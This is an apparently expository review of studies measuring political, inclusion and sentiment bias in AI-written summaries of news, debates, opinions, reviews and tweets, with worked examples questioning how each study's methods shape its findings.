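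The gap between praise and criticism of Republicans nearly vanishes in Chrome and Comet but remains large in Edge. The totals have the opposite weakness, since they understate how much a rare stance fades when some of its labels are false. For Chrome and Comet, the true figures are probably between those in the two tables.

Comparing the parties with each other avoids some of this difficulty. Praise was about equally rare for both parties, but Edge removed much more of the praise of Republicans. Criticism of Democrats was rarer than criticism of Republicans, yet all three browsers reduced it more, by either method. So there is some evidence that all three browsers lean toward Democrats in how they treat criticism, and strong evidence that Edge does in how it treats praise. The ideology scores support this for Edge but not for Chrome or Comet, whose summaries moved very slightly to the right.

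### Do the articles explain the difference?

After reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries, Xia and colleagues offer a partly innocent explanation. Praise in these articles usually came from positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a summary had to keep it.

By itself, this explanation predicts that praise of Democrats should also fade more often than criticism of them, but the difference was small. Xia and colleagues therefore add that articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. A summary can drop a side theme and still cover the main point. They note that 27% of the articles critical of Democrats were also favorable to Republicans, compared with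 14% of those critical of Republicans that were also favorable to Democrats.

This overlap is too small to explain the gap by itself. If the browsers ignored party and simply toned down criticism more often in articles that also praised the other side, they would have had to do so in about 93% of those articles and only 11% of the rest to produce the observed averages of 33.3% and 22.6%. Such a large difference is hard to believe. Criticism can also be a side theme in an article that praises nobody, so the explanation may cover more cases than the overlap suggests. But the evidence for that is a reading of five articles in each category, and Xia and colleagues claim only that the sources explain the asymmetry "at least partially".

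All three browsers summarized the same articles, so differences between articles can't explain differences between browsers. Xia and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for outlet, topic and article length. They estimated that the odds of toning down an article were higher in Edge than in Chrome, by a factor of 1.4 for left-leaning articles and about 7 for right-leaning ones.

The researchers read 15 sets of summaries side by side to see what Edge was doing. Comet wrote that one article *argues* that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it *discusses whether* Trump is responsible. Readers of Edge's sentence learn the question but not the writer's conclusion, although Edge also mentioned an argument that Trump's critic had oversimplified the facts.

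Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favorable to Democrats. This wording is too rare to explain Edge's results, but the difference suggests that Edge treated praise of Republicans as needing extra neutrality. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased.

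A stronger test would swap the parties within the same article, as Zhou and Tan did with Trump and Biden. That would rule out differences in how journalists write about the parties as an explanation.

### Anger, negativity and fear

The browsers changed emotional tone more than political direction. They toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of the others. For negative language, the figures were 34.8% and 8.8%. Fear changed least, with figures of 21.2% and 11.7%.

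Edge again made the largest changes. It toned down 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. Some anger appeared in 59% of all articles, but in only 20% of Edge's summaries, 33% of Chrome's, and 41% of Comet's. These changes are too large and too one-sided for random error to be the main cause, although GPT-5.2 agreed with the human annotator on only 80% of the anger labels and 74% of the fear labels.

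Xia and colleagues also looked at articles that became more negative or fearful in all three browsers. This usually happened because a summary stated a criticism or threat directly and dropped the context that had softened it. In two examples, the change required no false statement. An MSNBC article examined a proposal to send Americans checks from government savings over 20 paragraphs, with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened by stating that the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article began with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so readers learned how the fire started before learning that it was under control.

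Summaries tend to remove anger more than fear, partly because anger often lies in the writer's choice of words, most of which a summary replaces. Fear often comes from the events themselves, which a summary has to report. On immigration, crime and the Middle East, the browsers introduced fear at slightly higher rates than they removed it, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Models told to be faithful or partisan

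Kennedy and colleagues also found a pull toward the center, but they tested models directly, with their own prompts. The nine models wrote faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, as well as versions from the center, the left and the right, each about 100 tokens (a short paragraph) long. Gemini 3 Pro labeled them all.

Requests for a centrist summary almost always worked, with success rates from 89% to 97%. Requests for a partisan one often did not:

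| Model | Left-leaning when asked | Right-leaning when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Most of the failures landed in the center. A model asked for a right-leaning summary very rarely produced a left-leaning one.

The faithful summaries matter most for ordinary use, but their labels are hard to interpret because Gemini's labels often differ from those of AllSides. Gemini does not label everything as centrist, though, since it labeled 83% of Grok's attempts at a right-leaning summary as right-leaning. So a faithful summary that Gemini labels as centrist probably lacks the obvious signs of partisanship that models add on request. Kennedy and colleagues did not have Gemini label the 1,000 articles, so these labels don't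 show whether the articles had those signs.

Every model in the table produced left-leaning summaries more easily than right-leaning ones. This may be because Gemini was better at recognizing them, or because the models write the left's arguments more fluently. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious and that Grok has less of it, but they did not test this by comparing versions of a model with and without such training.

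In *What Stays and What Goes* (2026), Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi also gave chatbots custom prompts for summarizing news. According to Xia and colleagues, the three researchers found that summarizing reduced the ideological bias of the news, and that summaries differed between articles from liberal and conservative outlets. This more controlled study, in which the researchers chose the instructions, supports the results of the browser audit, which examined what users get under the companies' instructions.

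### Comparing a neutral summary with both sides' coverage

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) collected 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. They had four models write a neutral summary of the centrist article on each event, then measured whether the summary was more similar to the left-leaning article or the right-leaning one.

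They compared the texts' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If a summary has a similarity of 0.80 to the left's article and 0.81 to the right's, it is slightly closer to the right's.

Most summaries were about equally similar to the left and the right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries were closer to the right than GPT-4o-mini's by 0.005, DeepSeek-V3's by 0.004 and a small Qwen model's by 0.003. These differences were statistically significant, but the largest was only 0.14 standard deviations. The other three models did not differ significantly from one another.

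The four models can be compared fairly because they summarized the same articles, but the comparison does not show whether any of them moved its source to the left or right. To show that, Zhang and colleagues would also need to know how similar each original centrist article was to the two partisan ones. If the centrist articles were already closer to the right's coverage by 0.01, summaries that were closer to it by only 0.005 would have moved left.

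Similarity also depends on more than politics. A summary may resemble the right's article because both mention the same court ruling or because both are short. The paper contradicts itself about the summaries that most resemble both sides' coverage. It first describes them as closer to the right's articles and then concludes that they align with the left's, so that finding can't support either view.

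### A pro-Democratic lean in older models

Earlier studies found stronger evidence of distortion. *P³Sum* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported that existing summarizers changed the political stance of news articles in more than half of their summaries. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) used 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and found a consistent lean toward Democrats.

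Four models wrote three summaries of each article. One was supposed to match Democratic views, one Republican views, and one neither. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones, and calculated a Polarization Index:

*P* = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

"Diff" is how well a classifier distinguishes the two kinds of summary. If it distinguishes Democratic summaries from neutral ones 80% of the time and Republican summaries from neutral ones 84% of the time, *P* is −4%. A negative *P* means the neutral summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones.

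The average index was negative, indicating a liberal slant, for every topic, from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns. The most extreme result for any model was −9.49%, also for guns. These figures do not measure how much more liberal the summaries were than the articles, because the index does not use the articles. A faithful summary of left-leaning news would also push it below zero. Vijay and colleagues drew on a variety of outlets to balance the viewpoints but did not report how many articles came from each side.

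The index also depends on how the models play each partisan role. If a model writes a mild summary for Democrats and a caricature for Republicans, the Republican version will be easier to tell from the neutral one, even if the neutral one is balanced.

One example is more direct evidence of slant. An article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico. The supposedly neutral summary said there was an "urgent need for gun control and stricter gun laws", in nearly the same words as the Democratic summary. A reader would think this was the article's message.

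The four models were LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM-2, all from 2023. Three of them are tiny by today's standards, and small models of that period often followed instructions poorly. Guns are one of the topics on which the 2026 browsers shifted in the opposite direction, toning down 36% of left-leaning articles and 28% of right-leaning ones. The study is good evidence that asking a model for neutrality could fail badly in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how browsers behave now.

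### How one model could produce all these results

Studies have found summaries to be centrist, left-leaning or nearly neutral, and a single model could produce all three findings. If a hypothetical model kept 70% of each text's distance from a neutral point of −0.1, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), it would turn a left-leaning article at −0.6 into a summary at −0.45, and a right-leaning article at +0.6 into a summary at +0.39.

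An audit of partisan articles, like that of Xia and colleagues, would show that the model tones down both sides, and the right somewhat more. An audit of centrist articles, like that of Zhang and colleagues, would show the same model to be almost neutral, because it moves a text at 0 only to −0.03. Vijay and colleagues' method would compare those neutral summaries with partisan versions at, say, −0.5 (Democratic) and +0.5 (Republican). The index would show a lean to the left because the neutral summaries are slightly closer to the Democratic version.

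Coarse labels can make a small difference look large. If a judge calls everything between −0.4 and +0.4 centrist, the right-leaning article's summary, at +0.39, is labeled centrist, while the left-leaning article's summary, at −0.45, is still labeled left-leaning. The scores moved toward the center by 0.21 and 0.15, respectively. A study that counted only labels would report that the model neutralized every right-leaning article of this kind and none of the left-leaning ones.

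## Summaries of many opinions

A summary of many people's opinions can report each opinion accurately and still be slanted if it gives some people too much space. This unequal representation of speakers, groups or sources is called *inclusion bias*.

Suppose a city proposes to extend its rent cap and receives 100 comments, 60 for the proposal and 40 against. A model summarizes them in ten sentences, each of which accurately reports someone's comment. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), the comments average 0.6, and the summary's score is the share of its sentences that support the proposal:

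| Sentences for | Sentences against | Gap between the sides | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

The 5–5 summary treats the two sides equally, and the 6–4 summary represents them in proportion to their share of the comments. No summary can do both unless the comments are evenly divided. Equal space also hides which side is larger, since 60–40 and 40–60 splits both become 5–5. The 8–2 summary exaggerates the majority. A model that exaggerated the majority on every topic might have no overall political lean, because the majority is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but it would always give minorities less than their share of space.

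Giving both sides equal space can make a nearly settled question look open. To reduce this risk, a summary of 100 comments on a proposal can first state that 60 support it, then explain both sides' reasons at similar length. Studies often reward only one of these practices. In *MODS* (2025), a study of summaries about debatable questions, one scoring criterion gives top marks for explaining in depth why the answer could be yes and why it could be no, however many documents take each side.

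### Opinions that few people share

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that models tend to represent minority opinions less well. The study collected opinions from Americans and had 18 models summarize them. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored how well each summary captured each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Those who said yes got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used a program to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 and 0.04 lower on average. When they picked groups at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so random error does not explain the result.

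The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some people who thought their opinion was unusual had written something common but vague, for example that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. A vague opinion may be harder to capture in a summary, or harder for the scoring model to recognize. The lower scores also don't show that minorities got less than their share of the space, because even a proportional summary gives less space to a rare opinion.

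One remedy is to have the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but it is less reliable with smaller models, which may get the frequencies wrong.

### Left, center and right in the news

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested how 13 models combine news articles from different political sides. The models were four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and five sizes of Qwen2.5. The dataset, FairNews, has 742 articles about 181 events, with at least one article each from the left, the center and the right for every event. Each article's political label is AllSides' rating of its publisher.

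For one test, the researchers used only events with equal numbers of articles from each side, and a classifier estimated the political leaning of the summaries. They expected each side to get about 33%. These are the averages for each family of models:

| Family | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 | 44% | 9% | 47% |

In all 13 models, the center got less than its third (between 4% and 22%) and the right got more than its third. The effect of model size differed by family. In Gemma, the right's share rose from 38% in the smallest model to 66% in the largest. In Qwen, the left's share fell from 54% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. Shares changed much less with size in Llama.

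The shortage of centrist material may partly come from comparing two kinds of labels. The expected 33% is based on publisher labels, while the measured share is based on a classifier's labels for the text. If the classifier labeled only 10% of the text in a balanced set of articles as centrist, a summary with 10% would be faithful. The classifier was trained on data from *We Can Detect Your Bias*, a paper by Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues that collected 34,737 labeled articles. FairNews also uses it on single sentences, which contain much less evidence of a political side. The same problem affects the apparent lean to the right, though it matters less for comparisons between the families.

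### A centrist tone without the center

If the shortage is real, it does not contradict the finding that Xia and colleagues' browsers made slanted articles more neutral. A summary can leave out centrist sources and still sound centrist. Suppose a left-wing article says that the rent cap protects tenants, a right-wing article says that it stops construction, and a centrist article reports that the city's economists recommend a two-year trial. A model might write:

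> Supporters say the cap protects tenants, while critics say it discourages construction.

The summary is calmly worded and gives the two sides equal space, but it leaves out the trial. A disagreement may be easy to build a summary around, and a centrist article often belongs to neither side. Whether the summary counts as centrist also depends on how researchers score it. If half of its content scores −0.5 and the other half +0.5, the average is 0. A judge rating the whole text may then call it centrist, while a judge rating each part finds no centrist content.

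FairNews does not show that the summaries had a centrist tone. A separate program classified about 40% of their sentences as neutral in sentiment, a slightly smaller share than in the articles. Summaries by the largest Qwen model had the highest shares of both neutral sentences (53%) and centrist content (22%), which suggests that the political classifier may partly be responding to tone.

### Model size and fairness prompts

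Huang and colleagues measured equal and proportional representation across all 181 events. For equality, they labeled each sentence of a summary and calculated the gap between the largest and smallest shares of the three labels. For proportionality, they ran the classifier on the whole summary and compared its confidence in each label with the mix of articles.

In every family, the model with the smallest equality gap (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 1B and Qwen2.5 72B) was the worst at proportionality. The conflict between the two standards can't be the whole reason, because 75 of the events had exactly one article from each side, which made equal thirds the target under both. The scoring methods also differ. If the classifier confidently labels a whole summary centrist, the summary scores badly on proportionality even if its sentences are evenly divided.

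Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models as the best compromise across their five measures. These include how many of the people and organizations in the articles a summary mentions, and whether it keeps the articles' sentiment toward them. But the best size depends on the measure. The three models with the smallest equality gaps include the largest model in the study and one of the smallest.

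The researchers then tried four prompts on medium-sized models:

- An instruction to avoid political bias and separate facts from opinions.
- A description of the model as an unbiased assistant.
- A structured list of guidelines, such as identifying several viewpoints and summarizing one-sided articles proportionally.
- A prompt that named each article's publisher and political leaning and told the model not to equalize the viewpoints artificially.

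The structured list gave the most consistent improvements, but no prompt worked well for every family and measure. Naming the publishers improved neutral wording the most, but it also reduced the summaries' similarity to the articles the most. The prompts barely changed how well the summaries preserved sentiment toward people and organizations, and the summaries tended to mention slightly fewer of them.

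Having a model choose the fairest summary did not work reliably either. The largest model in each family compared summaries from every model in that family. This made Gemma's results more proportional but worse on most other measures, made Llama's more equal, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. The judge had instructions to reward both equal and proportional representation, but none on which mattered more when the two conflicted.

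### How well a summary represents each speaker

Readers of parliamentary debate summaries also need to know who said what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. They chose those years because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarized both the original multilingual transcript of each debate and its English translation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the 4B version of Gemma 3.

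To measure how faithfully a summary represents a speaker, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3, only the summary and asked it to extract everything attributed to that speaker. They then compared the extract with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. If the summary leaves the speaker out or credits their argument to someone else, the extract won't match the speech.

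BERTScore has two parts. *Recall* measures how much of the speech appears in the extract, so a group with low recall suffers from inclusion bias. *Precision* measures how much of the extract is supported by the speech, so low precision suggests that the summary misrepresents the speaker.

The researchers illustrate the method with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo wants pastries. When they compared whole texts, a faithful summary scored 0.79 and one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72. Comparing each speaker separately widened the gap, with scores of 0.77 and 0.50. But a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.56, slightly higher than the swap and a summary that omitted Ringo (0.51). A low score can therefore result from heavy rewording rather than an omission.

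The extraction step seems reliable. Three experts checked Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. Using other models for this step gave similar scores.

### Speaking order

When the models summarized a whole transcript in one step, they usually represented speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. The Claude models favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favored late ones and omitted many in the middle. Speaker order affected GPT-5 the least. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the pattern.

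The researchers also tried two methods that break the task into steps. In the one-level method, the model summarizes each speech, listing its issues, position, arguments and proposals, and then combines these notes into a summary of the debate. The two-level method adds a step in between, in which the model writes separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals. It then combines those four summaries.

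This table gives the fidelity scores at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the regression that Cunningham and colleagues published:

| Model | Start, one step | Middle, one step | End, one step | Start, two-level | Middle, two-level | End, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
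| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two-level method made representation more even and helped middle speakers in every model, but in the Claude models and GPT-5 it did so partly by representing those who spoke first less well. Gemma's representation of speakers was almost even only because it represented all of them poorly.

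The one-level method did not reliably fix the problem. With Phi-4, it raised the score at the end of the debate to about 0.55 but left the score in the middle at 0.08. The extra step probably helps because the model no longer has to work through a long list of speakers when it writes the final summary.

Order made no significant difference in FairNews, where a model usually had only three or four articles to combine, compared with an average of 25 speeches in the parliamentary debates. The number of texts can't be the only explanation, though, since the study of Americans' opinions also found no meaningful order effect with up to 300 opinions at a time. Those summaries did not have to name each person, so if the model missed one opinion, it could still pick up a similar one elsewhere in the list.

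### Language and party

Speeches in languages with less written material online had lower fidelity scores. The researchers estimated the amount of material from the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. One possible reason is that the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, which could have lost some of the meaning.

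The scoring could also produce this gap. The researchers compared the English extract with the speech in its original language, so only English speeches were scored within a single language. If BERTScore works less well across languages, especially uncommon ones, equally faithful summaries of the other speeches would get lower scores. The two-level method did little to close the gap, which was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

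Cunningham and colleagues compared parties using a regression that adjusted for when each person spoke. In the Claude models' summaries, speakers from left-of-center parties had higher fidelity scores than others, even in the one-step summaries. The difference was mainly in recall, so the summaries included more of what these speakers said but did not clearly misrepresent the others. Huang, Fayek and Zhang had similarly reported that older models favored left-of-center opinions when summarizing social media posts.

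In Phi-4, the party gap appeared only with the multi-step methods. The one-step summaries left out so many speakers in the middle that there was little room for a difference between parties. The multi-step summaries included more speakers, which made the model's preference among them measurable.

The two-level method therefore reduced the effect of speaking order but did not remove the differences between parties or languages. The party gap is not conclusive evidence of a political preference, because the regression did not adjust for speech length, and a summary can include a larger share of a short speech than of a long one. Swapping the speakers' party labels would be a stronger test.

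*Machine Minds and Political Divides*, a separate conference paper by Greene, Cross and Greene, also studies summaries of European Parliament debates. James Cross and Derek Greene worked on both papers. Here the researchers compare political positions estimated from the original speeches with those estimated from the summaries, which is closer to measuring a signed shift than the other paper's measure of fidelity to each speaker. They also examine whether summaries amplify gender stereotypes. The conference abstract gives no figures.

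### One summary for each side

Another way to avoid dividing the space is to write a separate summary for each side. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) introduced the PoliSum dataset to test this. It covers 907 controversies from The Flip Side, a US publication that presents opinions from both sides along with a short summary of each. A model gets about ten passages without political labels and must summarize the left's view and the right's view in one sentence each.

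Of the eleven models tested, the weaker ones drew about equally on both sides' passages, whichever side they were supposed to summarize. The stronger ones, such as GPT-4o, drew mostly on passages from the correct side. All the models took more from the first passage than from later ones. Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than The Flip Side's own, though GPT-4o's were about twice as long.

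Deas and McKeown also found signs of political bias in the automatic scores. BERTScore was higher for left-leaning summaries from most of the models, while two measures of factual consistency were higher for right-leaning ones. In one case, the left's summary scored 0.8 out of 100 on a consistency measure and the right's scored 94.4, although neither had a noticeable error. Since Cunningham and colleagues rely on BERTScore, part of the gap they found between parties could come from the measure.

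In a follow-up paper, *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had people identify the key points in the passages and the summaries. Given an ordinary request, a small Llama model on average included 1.3 of one side's key points, omitted 3.1 and added 0.8 that the passages did not support. Having several copies of the model debate, or the model criticize its own draft, helped only a little.

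Generating nine summaries and having another model pick the best worked better. The best results came from also training the Llama model to prefer the summaries that scored well. Its summaries then included 1.7 key points, omitted 2.5 and added 0.6 on average. Even though each side got its own summary, these summaries covered only 44% of that side's key points on average.

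## Sentiment in reviews and social media posts

Most product reviews aren't political, but a model can still make customers sound happier or unhappier than they were. Several studies report that models make reviews and posts more positive, while others report that they make them more neutral. Both can be true of the same model, because the average change in sentiment depends on what people originally wrote.

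### More positive or less emotional?

Suppose negative texts score −0.5 for sentiment and positive ones +0.5. One collection is 80% negative, like the replies to an airline after a canceled flight, and another is 80% positive, like the reviews of a popular toaster. One model keeps 70% of each text's distance from zero, and so compresses without favoring either side. Another adds 0.09 to every text. The average scores are:

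| Collection | Before | After compression | After adding 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Mostly positive | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

The two models have the same average in the mostly negative collection, so a researcher who studied only angry replies could not tell a model that makes every text more positive from one that moves every text toward neutral. The researcher could distinguish them by using the toaster reviews, which the second model makes less positive, or by examining positive and negative texts separately, even within one collection.

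If a model only narrows the range of sentiment in reviews, shoppers can still tell a good toaster from a bad one, though the gap looks smaller. If it makes every review more positive by the same amount, the gap stays the same, but every toaster looks better than it is.

### Summaries of single reviews and interviews

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models changed the sentiment of a text in 26.42% of summaries. The models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change of framing.

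The 26.42% is an average over six models and both kinds of text:

| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The average for reviews alone is 22.4%. All six models are old or small by current standards, but the two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, did not do better than the rest, and in the interviews they had by far the highest rates.

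A rate of change has no direction, so it can't distinguish a lean from compression or from random error. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down for the first four models. These are the figures for reviews, as percentages of all summaries, with totals added:

| Change of label | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini |
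|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 21.2 |
| Positive to negative | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **All downward changes** | **8.1** | **8.0** | **7.3** | **23.8** |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Negative to positive | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| **All upward changes** | **7.9** | **6.5** | **7.6** | **10.7** |

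The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. Three of the models lowered the sentiment of about as many reviews as they raised, and Phi-3 lowered more than twice as many as it raised, so this collection of reviews did not become more positive overall.

They could still lean toward positivity, because the totals depend on how many reviews were originally positive. If 70% of the reviews were positive and 20% negative, GPT-3.5 would have lowered the sentiment of 11% of the positive reviews and raised it in 27% of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, those rates would raise the average. Some of the difference between the rates could come from labeling errors, though, since a few false labels make up a larger share of the smaller group.

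In the interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. Llama 3 8B moved 89 interviews from negative to neutral and 80 from neutral to negative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these changes may come from interviews near the boundary between the two labels, which GPT-4o-mini could label either way. Phi-3's results are harder to explain this way, because it made 131 changes toward neutral and 73 away from it.

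### What counts as a change

An example from Alessa and colleagues shows how strictly they define a change of framing. A customer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful and praised its apps and wallpaper, but complained about the storage and returned it, planning to buy a different brand. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the customization and the apps, then the storage, the battery and the return. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the change counted as one of framing. But the customer's verdict was negative, and the summary may convey it more clearly than the review did, despite losing some of the praise.

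Long reviews often mix praise and complaints. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that for their study they chose the 1,000 longest reviews, which averaged about 2,180 tokens, or well over 1,000 words. The labels of short reviews might well change less often.

The judge's accuracy is also less certain than its test result suggests. GPT-4o-mini matched customers' own ratings for 92% of 500 reviews, but in that test it guessed a star rating, which the researchers converted to a label. In the study, it had to classify a text's "framing" in one word. The test also didn't include any summaries or interviews.

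One reviewer objected that the study has no human summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether people would change the sentiment less often. Alessa and colleagues agreed, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summaries are not an option. That is a good reason to measure the models' error rate, but it doesn't show how much of the 26.42% comes from the models and how much from shortening a mixed text and forcing it into one of three categories.

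### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of framing affects what people would buy, by showing 70 people either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original and 84% after reading the summary. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

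The 84% figure is 32 percentage points higher than the 52% figure, or 62% higher in relative terms, but the paper's abstract and the university's announcement both describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy.

The researchers chose only examples with extreme changes of framing, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The experiment therefore measures the effect of summaries that badly distort reviews in the seller's favor, not the effect of summaries in general.

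Such errors were uncommon. Changes from negative or neutral to positive together occurred in about 4% of review summaries for each of the four models in the table. If each of those raised buying intentions by 32 points, the average increase over all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Even that is an overestimate, because most of the 4% were probably milder than the chosen examples, and it ignores the more common changes from positive to neutral, which may put buyers off. Multiplying the 26.42% by the 32 points would give a much larger overestimate, because it treats every change of label as an extreme one in the seller's favor.

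The result is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the two percentages differ from what chance would produce, is 78. If the two groups of answers were about equal in size, there were about 660 decisions, or between nine and ten per person. Answers from the same person or about the same product are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this statistic implies. But even if the 660 decisions carried only as much information as 130 independent ones, the statistic would be about 15, far above the usual threshold of 3.8.

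The experiment can't settle how much of the difference comes from the false framing, because the people who read summaries also read something shorter and tidier. A third group given short, faithful summaries would have separated the two effects. If, for example, 60% of that group had chosen to buy, the false framing would account for 24 of the 32 points.

On a shopping site, people can usually read the reviews as well as the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied this situation with 278 Americans and four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags). Participants read a product's description, then either an Amazon summary or customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product at each stage. The researchers used real summaries and reversed the opinions where needed, so that a summary could agree or conflict with the reviews.

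When summaries and reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, as they do on Amazon's pages. Negative summaries also moved opinions more than positive ones. A wrongly negative summary may therefore affect a product's reputation more than a wrongly positive one, although the purchase experiment tested only wrongly positive summaries.

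### Rephrased tweets about climate change

Rephrasing is a cleaner test than summarizing, because the output can be as long as the source and need not omit anything. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School tested rephrasing in a *PNAS Nexus* study. They started with tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, before AI writing tools were common, and had a model paraphrase 50,000 of them within Twitter's character limit. The main model was GPT-4, which dates from 2023. DIGIT reports that the researchers scored the tweets with VADER, the word-list program.

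Maddox (2026), in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?*, reports that positive tweets became less positive and negative tweets less negative. The negative tweets changed somewhat more, and average sentiment rose slightly.

The small move is not enough to show that GPT-4 favored positive wording. Suppose the collection has equal numbers of negative and positive tweets, and the model keeps 70% of each tweet's distance from the neutral point. Two quite different situations then give the same result:

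| | Neutral point at 0 | Neutral point at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative tweet | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Average positive tweet | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Shift of negative tweets | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Shift of positive tweets | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Average shift | +0.03 | +0.03 |

On the left, the model has no lean, and the negative tweets move more because they started farther from zero. On the right, the two groups are equally extreme, and the model leans toward positivity. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to compare negative and positive tweets that started at the same distance from zero.

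The evidence that rephrasing compresses sentiment is stronger. Eshghi told DIGIT that rephrasing reduced the variation in sentiment, which regression to the mean would not do by itself. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a more advanced model, told the model to preserve the sentiment, or asked it to focus on correcting grammar. They also found it in thousands of product reviews, where both positive and negative sentiment weakened. A model that only made text more positive would have strengthened the positive sentiment.

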